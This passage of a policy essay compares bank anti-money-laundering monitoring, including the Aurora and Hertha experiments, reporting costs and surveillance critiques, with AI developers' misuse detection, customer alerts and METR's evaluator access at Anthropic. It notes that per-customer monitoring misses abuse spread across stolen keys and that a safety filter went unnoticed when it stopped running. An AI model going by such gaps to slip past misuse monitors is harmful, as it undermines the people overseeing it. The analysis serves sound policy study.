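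The first, Project Aurora, used synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. The data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The researchers planted laundering schemes in the data and compared four ways for banks to cooperate.

They first tried computing on fully encrypted transactions, but the encrypted files were too large even for machines with 70 gigabytes of memory. They then encrypted only sensitive details such as account numbers and added random noise to the payment data. Two of the arrangements also used federated learning, in which each participant trains a detector on its own data and shares only what the detector has learned. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* gives these results:

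| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fall in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One pool of protected data for all countries | About 75% | 80% |
| A pool in each country, with shared learning between countries | 70% | Over 75% |
| A separate pool in each country | About 60% | Not much less than 80% |
| No pool; banks share only what their detectors learn | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

The best arrangement found three times as many launderers as the baseline, a set of fixed rules that each bank applied alone. But the cooperating banks also used machine learning, which the baseline did not, so some of the gain came from better software. The arrangement without a pool helped each bank find launderers among its own customers, but it could miss the links between launderers at different banks. Monitoring that examines each AI customer's records separately can likewise miss the links when a thief spreads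 an attack over ten stolen keys.

The second experiment, Project Hertha, run with the Bank of England, gave a cleaner comparison because every party used equivalent software. It used artificial data that imitated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each bank could see everything about its own customers. The payment system operator could see payments between all the banks, but only each payment's time, amount and purpose, and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver.

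BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* reports that the banks alone found 44% of the criminal accounts and the payment operator alone found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. The gain was larger for types of scheme that were new to the software, where detection rose from 33% to 41%. Bank customers would have given up little privacy for this, since the operator received no names.

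A developer that kept only the timing, volume and scores of requests would be in roughly the operator's position, and Hertha suggests that such limited data can be surprisingly useful. But payment records show the amounts and destinations that make up most of what a launderer does, while much AI misuse is visible only in the text. The Hertha data also left out business accounts, and experts invented the crimes in it, so real launderers might be harder to find.

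Hertha also showed how much detectors depend on feedback. Software trained on confirmed cases found 39% of the criminal accounts, while software that looked for unusual behaviour found 6%. The researchers concluded that banks would have to keep telling the payment operator how their investigations ended. Anthropic did not announce a similar requirement for EFS customers. If customers don't volunteer which alerts were real, Anthropic will have trouble improving the detector.

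Few groups of banks have tried sharing real customers' data. Five Dutch banks began combining coded payment records in 2020 through a joint company, but wound it down after the European Union adopted stricter limits on such sharing. In Singapore, six large banks have been able since April 2024 to exchange details about a customer whose behaviour shows enough warning signs.

### What the system costs

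Criminals launder between $2 trillion and $5 trillion each year, according to estimates that the Bank for International Settlements quotes for Aurora. Authorities seize about 1% of it, or $20 billion to $50 billion. Firms spend about $274 billion on compliance, or between five and fourteen dollars for each dollar seized. This comparison leaves out crimes that the checks deter, which nobody can count, but the measurable return is poor.

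Most of the reports also seem to draw no response from law enforcement. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 banks. In a year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports brought a follow-up question from law enforcement. At those rates, 1,000 alerts would produce about 40 reports and one or two follow-up questions.

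Banks have an interest in making the reporting system look wasteful, and they may not know when a report is used, because investigators can use it without contacting them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2020 that 72% of staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in investigations. A database of reports can be valuable even if investigators never open most of them. But banks can be fined for missing a launderer and rarely suffer for reporting an honest customer, so they have good reason to file whenever they are unsure.

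These rules also harm honest customers. Checking a risky customer can cost a bank more than it earns from the account, so banks close such accounts or never open them, a practice called de-risking. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, partly for this reason. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banking. A one-person security firm that can't supply the certificates an AI developer asks for is in a similar position.

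American regulators have recently been easing the burden of anti-money-laundering rules. FinCEN ended ownership reporting for US companies in August 2026, and the Federal Reserve proposed in July to focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). However, Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that FATF and two other bodies concluded on 3 December that the United States was falling short in combating money laundering and terrorist financing.

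### The charge of mass surveillance

Critics object to the system even when it works. Banks file millions of reports a year about people whom no court has found reason to suspect, and federal agents can search the reports without a warrant. The ban on tipping off keeps people who are wrongly reported from correcting the record. For these reasons, scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have called on Congress to repeal much of the Bank Secrecy Act. Defenders reply that launderers depend on ordinary accounts, and that warning suspects would give them time to move the money.

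Suspicious activity reports can also leak. In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked reports that described about $2 trillion in transactions. The leak served the public by showing that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had themselves reported, but it also exposed untested accusations.

Opposition to anti-money-laundering rules sometimes succeeds. In 2020 FinCEN proposed requiring banks to collect and pass on identifying details for international transfers above $250, instead of $3,000, and applying the rule to cryptocurrency. FinCEN has now withdrawn the plan, which Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* calls controversial.

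### What AI developers lack

AI developers monitor for similar reasons but with much less law behind them.

| | US bank | AI developer with business customers |
|---|---|---|
| Why it monitors | The law requires it | Its own policies and contracts |
| Who receives a report | FinCEN | For most misuse, no designated body |
| Whether the customer learns of it | Telling the customer is a crime | EFS and PSP both alert the customer |
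| Protection from lawsuits over a report | Set out in federal law | Mostly contract terms |
| Who checks the monitoring | Government examiners | Customers, and evaluators whom the developer invites |

The main exception is the duty to report child sexual abuse material, which comes with some protection from lawsuits. California also requires large developers to report certain safety incidents, but these do not include suspicious behavior by a customer. Anthropic promised in June to notify the government of significant patterns of misuse, but that promise covers only one company. It is also unsettled how far the US law that limits voluntary disclosure of stored communications applies to AI developers, so a developer that voluntarily gives a customer's prompts to the police takes a legal risk that a bank does not.

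The biggest difference is who is told about an alert. A customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement praised EFS for giving it control of "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". A bank that gave a suspected launderer this control would break the law.

Banks do alert customers who are victims. If a thief uses a stolen card, the bank contacts the cardholder within minutes and may also file a report that the cardholder never sees. A developer could divide its alerts similarly, sending the customer signs of stolen keys but withholding signs that the customer is responsible. The software would have to tell the two apart, which is often hard at first. The customer would also have to accept that the developer receives secret alerts about its behaviour, whereas EFS appealed to banks largely because their own staff would handle the alerts.

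A legal duty to report would have the same drawbacks as the banking system. In the invented example used earlier, with the alarm set at 9 signs, about 39 of every 40 flagged accounts belonged to honest customers. If a developer had to report every flagged account in secret, the government would collect mostly false accusations against people who could not answer them. A narrower duty, such as one covering only confirmed work on biological weapons, would avoid much of this.

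When the customer is a bank, banking law provides some of the supervision that EFS lacks. Help Net Security observed that bank examiners care more about who holds the data and the keys than about a model's benchmark scores. Unlike software companies, banks have examiners who can already inspect their records and could ask to see their EFS alerts and what staff did about them.

### Examiners inside the developer

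Government examiners work full time inside the largest American banks and can demand any record, and a bank can't send them away. They can still miss a lot. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 after leaving about 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring for more than six years. It is hard for outsiders to notice that a safety check isn't running, as it was with Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

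Anthropic has used bank supervision as a model for its own oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the precedent in September 2026 when he promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions.

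SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison soon after Amodei made it. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR also has only about 35 employees, and it accepts free use of AI companies' models for its research, though not their money. Gyges also points to social and financial ties between the two organisations, though these don't prove that METR's judgements are biased.

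METR's work since then shows the value and limits of this access. METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose that these redactions had been made. It tells the public more than bank examiners do, since they normally can't publish anything about a particular bank, but it can't force Anthropic to change anything.

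METR's published assessments cover the risks from Anthropic's models and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. An examiner would need a different assignment to tell customers whether the misuse detector reads only what it should, or to tell outsiders whether anyone follows up on the alerts.
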